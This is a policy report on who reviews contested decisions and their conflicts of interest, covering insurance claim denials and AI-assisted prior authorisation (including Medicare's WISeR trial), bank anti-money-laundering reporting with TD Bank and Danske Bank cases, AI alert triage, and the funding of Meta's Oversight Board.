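Medicare Advantage plans are more generous than commercial insurers for some services but not others. According to *Variation in medical claim denials*, Medicare Advantage plans eventually paid 60.8% of the bills they had first denied for the services of doctors and other professionals, compared with 46.4% for commercial insurers. For hospital stays, Medicare Advantage plans paid 58.5% and commercial insurers 72.8%. These rates seem to count every initial denial, whether or not anyone appealed, so they are only a rough test of the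 inspector general's suggestion.

Automatic review probably makes plans more careful about the denials they uphold, but nobody has measured by how much. A state could find out cheaply by introducing automatic review for a random half of its Medicaid plans and comparing how often the plans in each half reverse their own denials.

### What outside doctors decided in New York

Outside reviewers in New York overturned 46.7% of insurers' refusals in 51,394 external appeals that closed between May 2019 and December 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*. The figures come from a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago, Ayesha Rahim of Brown University and colleagues, which several news outlets covered in April 2026.

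The rate was 78.4% for home health care and 45.1% for cancer. Healthcare Dive reports that it also varied by insurer, from about 36% at MetroPlus to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living.

The insurer's doctors had normally reviewed these cases twice, first for the original decision and again on internal appeal, yet outside doctors still disagreed with them nearly half the time. This is a more serious challenge to in-house review than a high reversal rate on internal appeals, because those reversals at least show the insurer correcting itself.

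The high reversal rate does not show that the insurers' doctors were biased. Patients chose which refusals to take further, and probably chose the ones they thought they could win. Bruch and colleagues assumed that every reversal was correct, and Bruch told Clark that outside reviewers may have received more information than the insurer had. Rahim said that without a comparison group, they could not tell whether the high rate was due to the outside doctors' involvement or the type of case.

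Between 2019 and 2025, the number of external appeals rose from 4,128 to 9,805 a year, and the share that ended in a reversal rose from 38% to 52.5%. That share should have fallen if the additional patients had weaker cases. Insurers' decisions may have become worse, or patients may have become better at presenting their cases, possibly with help from AI tools that draft appeal letters.

A study in *Health Affairs* found that health plans lost a similar share of cases, 46% of 51,236 in four states from 2019 to 2023, according to *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* in Becker's. About 65% of those cases came from New York, so the study adds less support than it seems to. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department separately reports that outside reviewers there have overturned about 48% of eligible refusals since 2024.

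These rulings by American medical reviewers bind the insurer, which has to pay for the treatment when it loses. Dispute settlement bodies in the EU can only recommend that a platform restore a post. The American reviewers still see only the cases that patients bring them, and the EU bodies are similarly limited to the disputes brought to them.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

Several US states have responded to insurers' use of AI by requiring a clinician to make or check each refusal of care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. It prohibits AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on that ground.

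The Arizona Legislature's *Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires the medical director to "individually review the denial" before an insurer refuses prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

The Arizona section bars a doctor from approving the software's refusals in bulk. It should also bar her from merely following a nurse or a manager, since it applies to recommendations from any source. But "independent" here describes only how the director should think. The section does not make her independent of the insurer, because it does not cover who pays her, who can dismiss her or whether she has a target to meet.

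It also sets no minimum time. A director with 60 refusals to review in a day would need ten hours to spend ten minutes on each. She could comply by opening every file, glancing at the summary and agreeing, and an inspector who saw only her signature would find nothing wrong.

California's law has a similar gap. It requires a person rather than a machine to make the decision to refuse care, but that person can still work for the insurer. Laws like these might work well against automation, but insurers had a financial reason to refuse care long before they used software, and sending each refusal back to the insurer's own doctor doesn't remove it. Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review does more to address the conflict of interest, although it doesn't address AI.

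### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients have sued insurers over refusals that they say doctors reviewed only as a formality. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, allege that Cigna's software flagged bills that did not match its list of approved tests for a diagnosis, and that its doctors then rejected them in batches. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

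Cigna replied that the software is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it doesn't keep anyone from getting care because it runs only after treatment. That answers part of the complaint, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill has still been harmed. If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, having a different employer would not have made much difference, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly.

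*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, concerns a naviHealth tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the tool's estimate and disciplined those who did not. If this is true, the company used its power over employees' jobs to stop them from overriding the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan.

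The Lokken complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. That reversal rate isn't an error rate, because it leaves out refusals that patients never appealed. The inspector general found an even higher reversal rate of 97% for naviHealth's refusals of nursing-facility care, but patients appealed only 18% of all such refusals in the study, so the rate doesn't show how many of the rest were wrong.

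In 2025, the judges in both cases dismissed some claims and let others proceed. They ruled on which claims the law allows and did not decide how the insurers' reviewers worked. Healthcare Dive reports that patients have also sued Humana over similar refusals. It cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS denied far more requests after they began using algorithmic tools.

### WISeR: contractors who share in the savings

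Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Patients there now need approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

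Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS pays each AI company a percentage of the savings it attributes to that company's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that CMS calculates these savings from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid only the cost of their reviews.

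CMS added three safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on quality measures.

Even with the second safeguard, a wrong denial still pays the company at least as much as a correct approval. Suppose a procedure costs $5,000 and the company's share of the savings is 10%. If it approves the request, it earns nothing. If it wrongly denies the request, it earns $500 when the patient accepts the decision and nothing when the patient wins an appeal.

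The company would seldom have to give up the $500 if patients appealed as rarely as they have in the past. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorisation denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of denials were reversed. Wrong denials are presumably reversed more often than correct ones, but even if patients overturned one wrong denial in five, the company would still gain an average of $400 from each. At that rate, CMS would have to take back the $500 and fine the company another $2,000 for every lost appeal to remove the incentive.

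CMS can also withhold payments or end a company's contract, and either penalty may deter companies more than losing appeals does. The strength of the quality measures depends on what they count. Prompt letters and a working website are easy to measure, but only rechecking the medical decisions would show whether a company was refusing too much.

The clinicians who review WISeR denials are in-house reviewers, because the technology companies employ or direct them. They may well receive a flat salary, but some agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment did too, and they still favoured their clients. The clinicians also judge the output of their employer's product. Each time they reject a proposed denial, the company loses a payment and there is more evidence that its software makes mistakes.

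### The government's letters

Between January and March 2026, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit and published them in October.

| Company | State | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some up to 23 days old, when the limit was three days |
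| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to patients or providers |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | An online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical, and that they had not affected the clinical reviews. The published records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

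Most of these failures look like the result of a rushed start rather than self-interest. The letter to Virtix is the exception, because it questioned the denials themselves. But a company can benefit from delay without planning it. If a patient gives up before she gets an answer, her request does not lead to a paid claim, and under the formula as GAO describes it, that might count as a saving.

Patients and hospitals have reported long delays. According to Hanson, a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets an injection for back pain every three months. He spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only on arrival that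 he needed approval.

Cohen (2026) writes for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records EFF obtained include reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the programme and chose what to emphasise. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed, and they cover only the first three months.

### The case for paying reviewers to find waste

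CMS says it chose services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and notes that Medicare Advantage plans already use AI to speed up reviews and detect fraud. Unnecessary care can also hurt patients, since an implant or a spinal injection carries risks even when it does no good.

Medicare has some evidence that prior authorisation can save money safely. An earlier programme for non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years, and CMS extended it to the whole country after finding that it met its conditions, which included preserving access to care. This is better evidence for prior authorisation than for WISeR's way of paying for it.

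Paying a company when Medicare doesn't pay gives it a reason to look hard for waste, which a reviewer paid only for her costs may lack. Supporters could also argue that such a company might balance the doctors and manufacturers who earn money when Medicare pays. But rewarding only one answer is a crude way to encourage effort. CMS could instead reward accuracy, as the Gujarat reform did, by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of approvals and denials.

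Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of prior authorisation requests in 2024, before any contractor had a share in the savings from these reviews, so a high denial rate under WISeR would not by itself show that the payments bias reviewers. CMS could test the effect by randomly assigning similar requests to companies with and without a share in the savings.

Congress may end the trial before anyone runs such a test. GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR effectively gave the companies authority over some payment decisions, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left it running and expires on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress ends it, the trial is due to last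 until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more regions and services.

### When the AI company earns more by saying yes

An AI health service that treats patients directly can have the opposite incentive. Suppose an app charges $20 to renew a prescription, and its software passes doubtful requests to doctors who work for the company. A man asks to renew his blood pressure drug, and his answers suggest it may be damaging his kidneys. If the doctor approves the renewal, the company earns its fee and keeps a customer. If she tells him to have a blood test first, he may go to another app.

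Requiring by law that a doctor make the decision would not remove this conflict, just as it does not remove it at an insurer. An appeal system would help even less, because a patient who gets the drug he asked for has no reason to appeal. The company could truthfully report that a physician had reviewed every doubtful case and that hardly anyone had complained. To find the renewals that the company's doctors should have refused, an outside reviewer would have to read a random sample of the approvals and check what happened to the patients.

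## Bank compliance: employees with a legal duty to report to the state

Governments require banks to look for and report money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. They don't rely on complaints because a criminal whose payment goes through is unlikely to make one. The bank's own employees decide what to report, although the bank earns fees from the customers they would be reporting.

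### From an alert to a report

Suppose a furniture importer in New Jersey usually receives about $20,000 a month from local shops. Then it receives $180,000 from a company it has never dealt with and sends $175,000 abroad the next morning. The bank's monitoring software compares the payments with the customer's history and known laundering patterns, and produces an alert.

An analyst opens the alert and looks for an innocent explanation. She closes the alert if she finds one and otherwise passes it to an investigator, who may ask the importer for an invoice. The bank's compliance officer, or someone acting for her, then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports and makes them available to investigators.

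The officer doesn't need proof of a crime. Under the rules of the FDIC, one of the main US bank regulators, a payment can be reportable if it is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. An order from a new hotel might explain the $180,000. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect, according to OCC's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

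The importer's account manager may know the business well and consider a report unnecessary. Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) write in *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* that the compliance officer decides when the two disagree. This gives her more power than the insurer's front-line reviewer, who could be overruled by a manager, or a data protection officer, who can only advise.

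### What the law takes out of the bank's hands

The bank hires the compliance officer, pays her and buys the software that selects her cases, but it can't refuse to report because reporting is bad for business. The Bank Secrecy Act, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows the Treasury to require reports from banks and from their directors, officers, employees and agents. The state also sets a deadline and secrecy rules, and provides legal protection. OpenAI, by contrast, set its own threshold for telling the police about a ChatGPT user.

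The same Act protects the bank and its employees from lawsuits over a report, as Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* explains. Even if the importer is innocent, it cannot win damages from the analyst who wrote the report.

The importer will probably never learn that a report exists. Telling a customer about one is illegal, because doing so could warn a suspect or endanger the person who filed the report. The bank can still discuss the payment. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the banking regulators, confirms that a bank may ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. It may do so even if the customer could then guess that a report was filed.

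Secrecy also prevents appeals, which are a check on decisions in most other fields. A user can challenge a removed post and a patient can challenge a refused treatment, but nobody can challenge a report they don't know about. Without appeals, there is no reversal rate, and an innocent customer whose account the bank closes can't correct a mistake in the report. If the bank decides not to report, the victims of the crime behind the payment can't object either.

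### Protecting compliance staff from the business side

US examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the bank regulators. According to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, the board of directors must appoint the compliance officer and make sure the officer has enough authority, independence and resources. Signs of independence include a line of communication to the board and freedom from undue influence by the departments that bring in revenue. The board also receives notice of the reports the bank has filed.

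Many compliance employees are further from the board than the officer is. FFIEC's *Program Structures* warns of a conflict of interest when they report to the manager of a business line. It suggests four safeguards:

- Compliance staff also report to an independent function, such as the corporate compliance department.
- They take part in decisions about new products, difficult customers and whether to file reports.
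- The bank has a process for settling disputes between compliance staff and business managers objectively.
- The bank protects their objectivity if it gives them other jobs as well.

The FFIEC observes that compliance often works best when compliance staff have strong working relationships with the business side. An account manager can quickly explain why a furniture importer has an unusual order, but he can also talk the analyst out of filing a report in the same conversation.

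The law also requires independent testing of the whole programme. Testers can be employees, so the testing resembles internal audit's role in the Three Lines Model more than external review. In a rule proposed in April, FinCEN (2026) explains that the compliance officer and people who report to her would generally not be independent enough to do the testing. An outside consultant who helped write the bank's procedures could also have a conflict, because she would be reviewing her own work.

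The same proposal would limit what testers can criticise. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that auditors should use objective criteria and should not substitute their "subjective judgment" for the bank's. This could stop an auditor from demanding pointless paperwork, but it could also discourage one from objecting that a bank has labelled its most profitable customers low-risk, since risk ratings depend heavily on judgement. Under the proposal, auditors could still challenge a bank whose spending doesn't match its own risk assessment.

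The proposed rule was not yet final in the autumn. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

International guidance is similar. In 2005 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets common standards, recommended that the compliance function have formal status, a head of compliance, access to the information it needs, and staff without conflicting duties. It also warned against tying compliance employees' pay to the results of the business line they oversee. The Federal Reserve later endorsed these principles for banks of every size.

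The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, will make some of these protections binding from July 2027. Article 11 requires a bank to protect its compliance officer from retaliation and to keep commercial interests from unduly influencing her decisions. These protections don't guarantee her job, but if the bank removes her, it must tell its supervisor and state whether the removal relates to her work. The GDPR requires no such notice when a data protection officer is dismissed.

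### Effective challenge, and what happened to SR 11-7

These protections cover bank employees, but software selects which payments they see. For 15 years the main US guidance on checking such software was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. One of its central principles was "effective challenge", which meant that knowledgeable people who did not build a model should examine it critically and be able to get it changed.

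On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC and the FDIC adopted the same text.

The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A statistician who finds that the monitoring model ignores cheques can't ensure it is fixed if the head of payments can shelve her memo. A good reviewer of individual cases needs much the same expertise, independence and standing.

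However, the new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs its models unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also covers only part of the software that a bank might use on the importer's payment:

| Type of software | Example | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
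|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with no statistical basis | Flag any transfer abroad above $100,000 | No |
| Statistical or machine-learning model | Score each alert by how suspicious it looks | Yes |
| Generative or agentic AI | Read the file, write a summary and propose closing the alert | No |

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. They expect banks to choose suitable controls themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. For now, banks have no specific guidance on who should challenge the software that comes closest to replacing the analyst's judgement.

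### TD Bank: the cases reviewers never saw

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest retail bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor.

The bank had left entire categories of payment out of its automated monitoring, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bills. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them.

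Most of the unmonitored $18.3 trillion was ordinary money, and nobody knows how much of it a better system would have flagged. But analysts could not investigate alerts the software never produced, however skilled or independent they were.

Limited spending explains much of the gap. A Department of Justice court filing describes a "flat cost paradigm", under which executives expected budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, not to rise from year to year. TD Bank hardly changed its monitoring programme from 2014 to 2022 and postponed or cancelled projects that would have improved it, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

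Branch employees can also report suspicions internally, and their reports might have caught some of what the software missed. But the Department of Justice found that the bank had told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

Independence failed in the selection of cases, because the bank controlled which ones reached its reviewers. A manager who keeps the budget flat can prevent cases from reaching reviewers without ever knowing which ones, whereas overruling an analyst means rejecting a particular finding and may leave a record. FFIEC seems to have foreseen this problem. Its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* tells examiners that a bank should not set the volume of alerts solely to suit its existing staff.

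The third group would stress that TD Bank's reviewers also lacked resources, but their employer chose not to provide them. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri attributed the shortage to the bank's decade of placing "profits over compliance".

Regulators and the bank's own internal auditors had raised concerns about the monitoring, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. Internal audit, the best-protected part of the bank, had therefore reported at least some of the problem, but the bank didn't correct it.

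This evidence is stronger than the allegations against OpenAI or UnitedHealth, because TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements. It admitted no further facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which settled a separate civil case.

### Danske Bank: the warnings that reached the top

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served thousands of customers from outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. About €200 billion passed through their accounts from 2007 to 2015, according to a 2018 investigation by the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which the bank had hired.

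In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit, warned executives in Copenhagen that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. Internal auditors visited early in 2014 and confirmed serious problems. The bank still took about two years to finish closing the accounts.

In December 2022, Danske Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls so that it could keep moving the customers' dollars. The US Department of Justice said the bank had known by February 2014 that some of these customers were making highly suspicious payments.

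At TD Bank, many cases never reached a reviewer. In Estonia, people had recognised the danger and described it in writing, but the final decision was not independent, because it lay with managers for whom these customers were a valuable source of profit. The bank's own inquiry concluded that the Estonian branch's control staff were not independent enough of the branch.

Head office in Copenhagen also had trouble checking what the branch told it, because the branch had its own computer system and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. A reporting line to head office is less useful if head office can't read the files. But these problems don't excuse the delay after early 2014, when executives had both Wilkinson's warning and the auditors' findings.

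Both cases became public because the failures were unusually large, so they are weak evidence about banks in general. They do show that a legal duty to report is not enough if the bank can reduce the number of cases that reach reviewers or leave warnings unanswered.

### Why banks report too much

Other banks report too much. A compliance officer who files an unnecessary report has little to fear, because the customer doesn't know about it and can't successfully sue over it. If she doesn't file and the customer turns out to be a money launderer, an examiner may ask why. This leads to defensive reporting, in which banks file more to protect themselves than to help investigators.

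Suppose a report costs the bank $300 in staff time, and missing a launderer costs it $300,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The bank then saves money by reporting any customer with more than a 0.1% chance of being a launderer. Now suppose missing a launderer also does $300,000 of harm to the public, and a false report costs the customer $2,000, because the bank often closes the account. The public would then want a report only when that chance is above about 0.8%. The bank ignores the customer's loss, so its threshold is too low, unlike the online marketplace's, which was too high because the marketplace ignored the harm from fires.

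FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

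European figures are similar. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports any further.

Reports that get no follow-up may still be useful. An investigator can search the database without contacting the bank, and a report that adds nothing today may connect two suspects years later. From a survey, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious activity. FinCEN can also analyse reports in bulk, and in September 2026 it linked 33,904 of them to about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster.

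The banks' survey measures how often a report prompts a call, and the government's measures how many investigators find the database useful. The government's figure could stay high even if half the reports were worthless. To find out how many reports banks could safely stop filing, FinCEN would have to trace a random sample through later investigations, including searches that the bank never hears about. The banks also have an interest in showing that reports are useless, since they pay for writing them.

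Regulators have tried to reduce unnecessary filing. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some criminals split their deposits to stay below that limit, a practice called structuring. In October 2025 regulators clarified that a bank has to file a suspicious activity report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer is trying to avoid the cash report, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). A restaurant that deposits $9,500 after a good weekend is not suspicious just because the amount is close to the limit.

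The regulators also confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* quotes Treasury Undersecretary Hurley, who considers time spent on such records a distraction from protecting Americans. The change should make defensive reporting less tempting, because an officer who needs as long to justify closing a case as to write a report has a reason to file just to be safe.

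But an independent tester needs records of closed cases to find the launderers a bank missed. Wipfli's *New SAR guidance* points out that past enforcement actions required banks to improve these records, and that examiners are supposed to sample banks' decisions. The examination manual's section on suspicious activity does not yet reflect the newer guidance, so FFIEC directs examiners to that guidance until the section is updated.

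A bank could get most of the benefit of both approaches by writing one sentence for each closed case and a full explanation for a few chosen at random. FinCEN suggests that banks that choose to keep a record can usually make it short.

### The MoneyGram compliance officer

An officer has even more reason to report when she could be penalized personally. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, until 2008. Fraudsters had used some of its outlets to collect money from their victims, many of them elderly. In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally, accusing him of failing to shut down outlets that he had reason to believe were involved in the fraud.

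Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against companies. A federal court in Minnesota disagreed in January 2016. He settled in May 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban on compliance work at money transfer companies.

In the settlement, the compliance officer accepted responsibility for organising the work so that analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive the fraud department's information on suspect outlets. The analysts had a legal duty to report but lacked the facts they needed, much like the appeal body that never received the disputed post. Here the compliance officer himself controlled the information, so even an independent officer can run a department that misses suspicious activity.

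Personal liability can strengthen an officer's position inside the firm. When an account manager asks her to overlook a payment, she can answer that she would be risking her own savings. It can also make her report everything, or discourage good people from taking the job. One settlement isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. A fairer rule would distinguish an officer who ignored a clear warning from one who made a reasonable mistake or asked for staff and didn't get them. If TD Bank's analysts had been personally liable for every payment they missed, they would have been held responsible for the effects of a budget their executives set.

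### AI and the alert queue

Banks have long used software to produce alerts, and they increasingly use AI to sort them. A model can score each alert so that analysts start with the most suspicious, or close those it classifies as harmless. Generative AI can also gather documents and draft the report. HSBC, working with Google, reported in 2023 that its AI system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old one while cutting alerts by about 60%. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how many launderers both systems missed.

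The effect of AI sorting on the quality of review depends on how the bank uses the time it saves. Suppose analysts handle 10,000 alerts a month at 15 minutes each. Of these, 400 deserve a report, and the analysts miss 80 (20%). The bank then lets an AI system close 6,000 alerts, including 30 that deserved a report.

| | Time per remaining alert | Missed by AI | Missed by analysts | Total missed |
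|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 minutes | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| AI, same number of analysts | 37.5 minutes | 30 | 37 | 67 |
| AI, 60% fewer analysts | 15 minutes | 30 | 74 | 104 |

The second row assumes that the extra time halves the analysts' error rate to 10%. With the same software, the bank misses fewer cases if it keeps its analysts and more if it cuts them. A bank that wants to keep its costs flat has an obvious reason to choose the third row, and it could truthfully announce that AI had removed 6,000 alerts from the queue.

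American supervisors are encouraging banks to use AI. Under the April proposal, when deciding whether to take enforcement action, FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools such as AI that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. FinCEN also shares the industry's concern about the burden of applying model-risk principles to these programmes. If a bank has designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally act only against a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.

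That could help banks replace crude rules that give analysts too many false alarms. But a bank has less reason to look for the 30 cases the system wrongly closed if it expects credit for using AI and little criticism of how it checks the AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes leaving banks to work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves.

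The EU regulation is stricter about some automated decisions. Article 76 requires "meaningful human intervention" when AI contributes to a decision to refuse a customer or end the relationship, but it doesn't list closing an alert among these decisions. It therefore protects the importer from an automated account closure more clearly than it protects the public from an AI system that wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer.

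Banks already look for overlooked cases through below-the-line testing, in which analysts examine a sample of payments that fell just short of triggering an alert. Analysts could sample alerts closed by AI in the same way. In the example, a random sample of 600 of the 6,000 closed alerts would contain about three that deserved a report. With so few, the bank would need to repeat the test for several months to get a reliable estimate. It would also need testers who don't answer to whoever bought the software, and a written record of why the system closed each alert.

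## Whether outside reviewers stay independent of the firms that pay them

A bank can hire outside testers so that they don't answer to whoever bought its software, but it would still choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. The auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution under a similar arrangement. Whether outside review removes the conflict of interest depends on how much of that power the firm gives up. Meta's Oversight Board, American external medical review and the evaluators now working inside AI companies divide that power differently.

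### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review a small number of its hardest moderation decisions. Users can appeal to it, Meta can refer cases, and the board chooses which ones to hear. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but need not adopt them, as Tolomia (2026) explains in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. The board could therefore make Meta restore the knife-maker's photograph but could only recommend retraining the system that removed it.

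Meta sometimes reverses its decisions before the board rules on them. When the board took up an appeal about an educational Instagram video on the anatomy of the vulva, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen.

Board members have fairly secure positions. Under the board's charter, they serve three-year terms, and the trustees who appoint them may remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to select the other original members.

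Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already paid in. The board has received over $280 million from Meta and issued more than 200 binding rulings in about five years, according to Engadget figures that Tolomia cites. That is roughly $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also pays for policy advice and some of it may be unspent.

In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had promised enough money to keep the board running through 2028. Carozza gave no figure, but heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* reports $13 million, citing Reuters. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. If the $13 million has to cover all of 2028, the board will have less than half of its earlier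 minimum for that year, unless the trust has savings. When Carozza made the announcement, Meta had transferred only part of the 2028 money because the two sides were still discussing the board's future.

A member of the Oversight Board can rule against Meta without risking her pay this year, but the board needs Meta to add money to its trust again before the end of 2028. The Supreme Court of Canada described this difference between individual and institutional independence. The trust delays the effect of any decision by Meta to stop funding the board, so it protects the board least when the money is about to run out.

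The board doesn't seem to have become timid. In April 2025 it publicly criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration. It has recently ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman, and a deepfake of a British politician that contained hate speech against refugees. But Meta loses little by removing a video, so these rulings are weak evidence of independence. The smaller payment came a year after the criticism, when Meta was also planning to spend less on outside moderators, so it may not have been a punishment.

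The board would depend less on Meta if it had other clients. It has tried to work with AI companies, but this would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not moved forward with those changes. Meta therefore influences whether the board can find another source of income, as well as how much it receives from Meta.

### Doctors assigned by the state

American external medical review is better protected against the firm choosing its own reviewer. Cases go to independent review organisations, companies that find doctors to read the files. Under the federal regulation implementing this part of the Affordable Care Act, the insurer pays for the review and the patient pays at most a small filing fee. In state-run reviews, however, neither the insurer nor the patient may choose the organisation. The state or another independent body assigns each case at random, in rotation or by some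 other impartial method.

The regulation also bars insurers, and trade associations of insurers or healthcare providers, from owning or controlling a review organisation. Neither the organisation nor the reviewing doctor may have a material professional, family or financial tie to the insurer, the patient or the doctor who recommended the treatment. The patient can send extra documents, so the insurer doesn't control everything the reviewer reads.

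Some plans, including many that employers fund themselves, use a federal process that gives them more influence. A plan using private reviewers under this process signs contracts with at least three review organisations and rotates cases among them, or assigns cases by another unbiased method. It may not reward them for upholding refusals. It can't steer a particular case to a reviewer likely to side with it, but it chooses which organisations to contract with.

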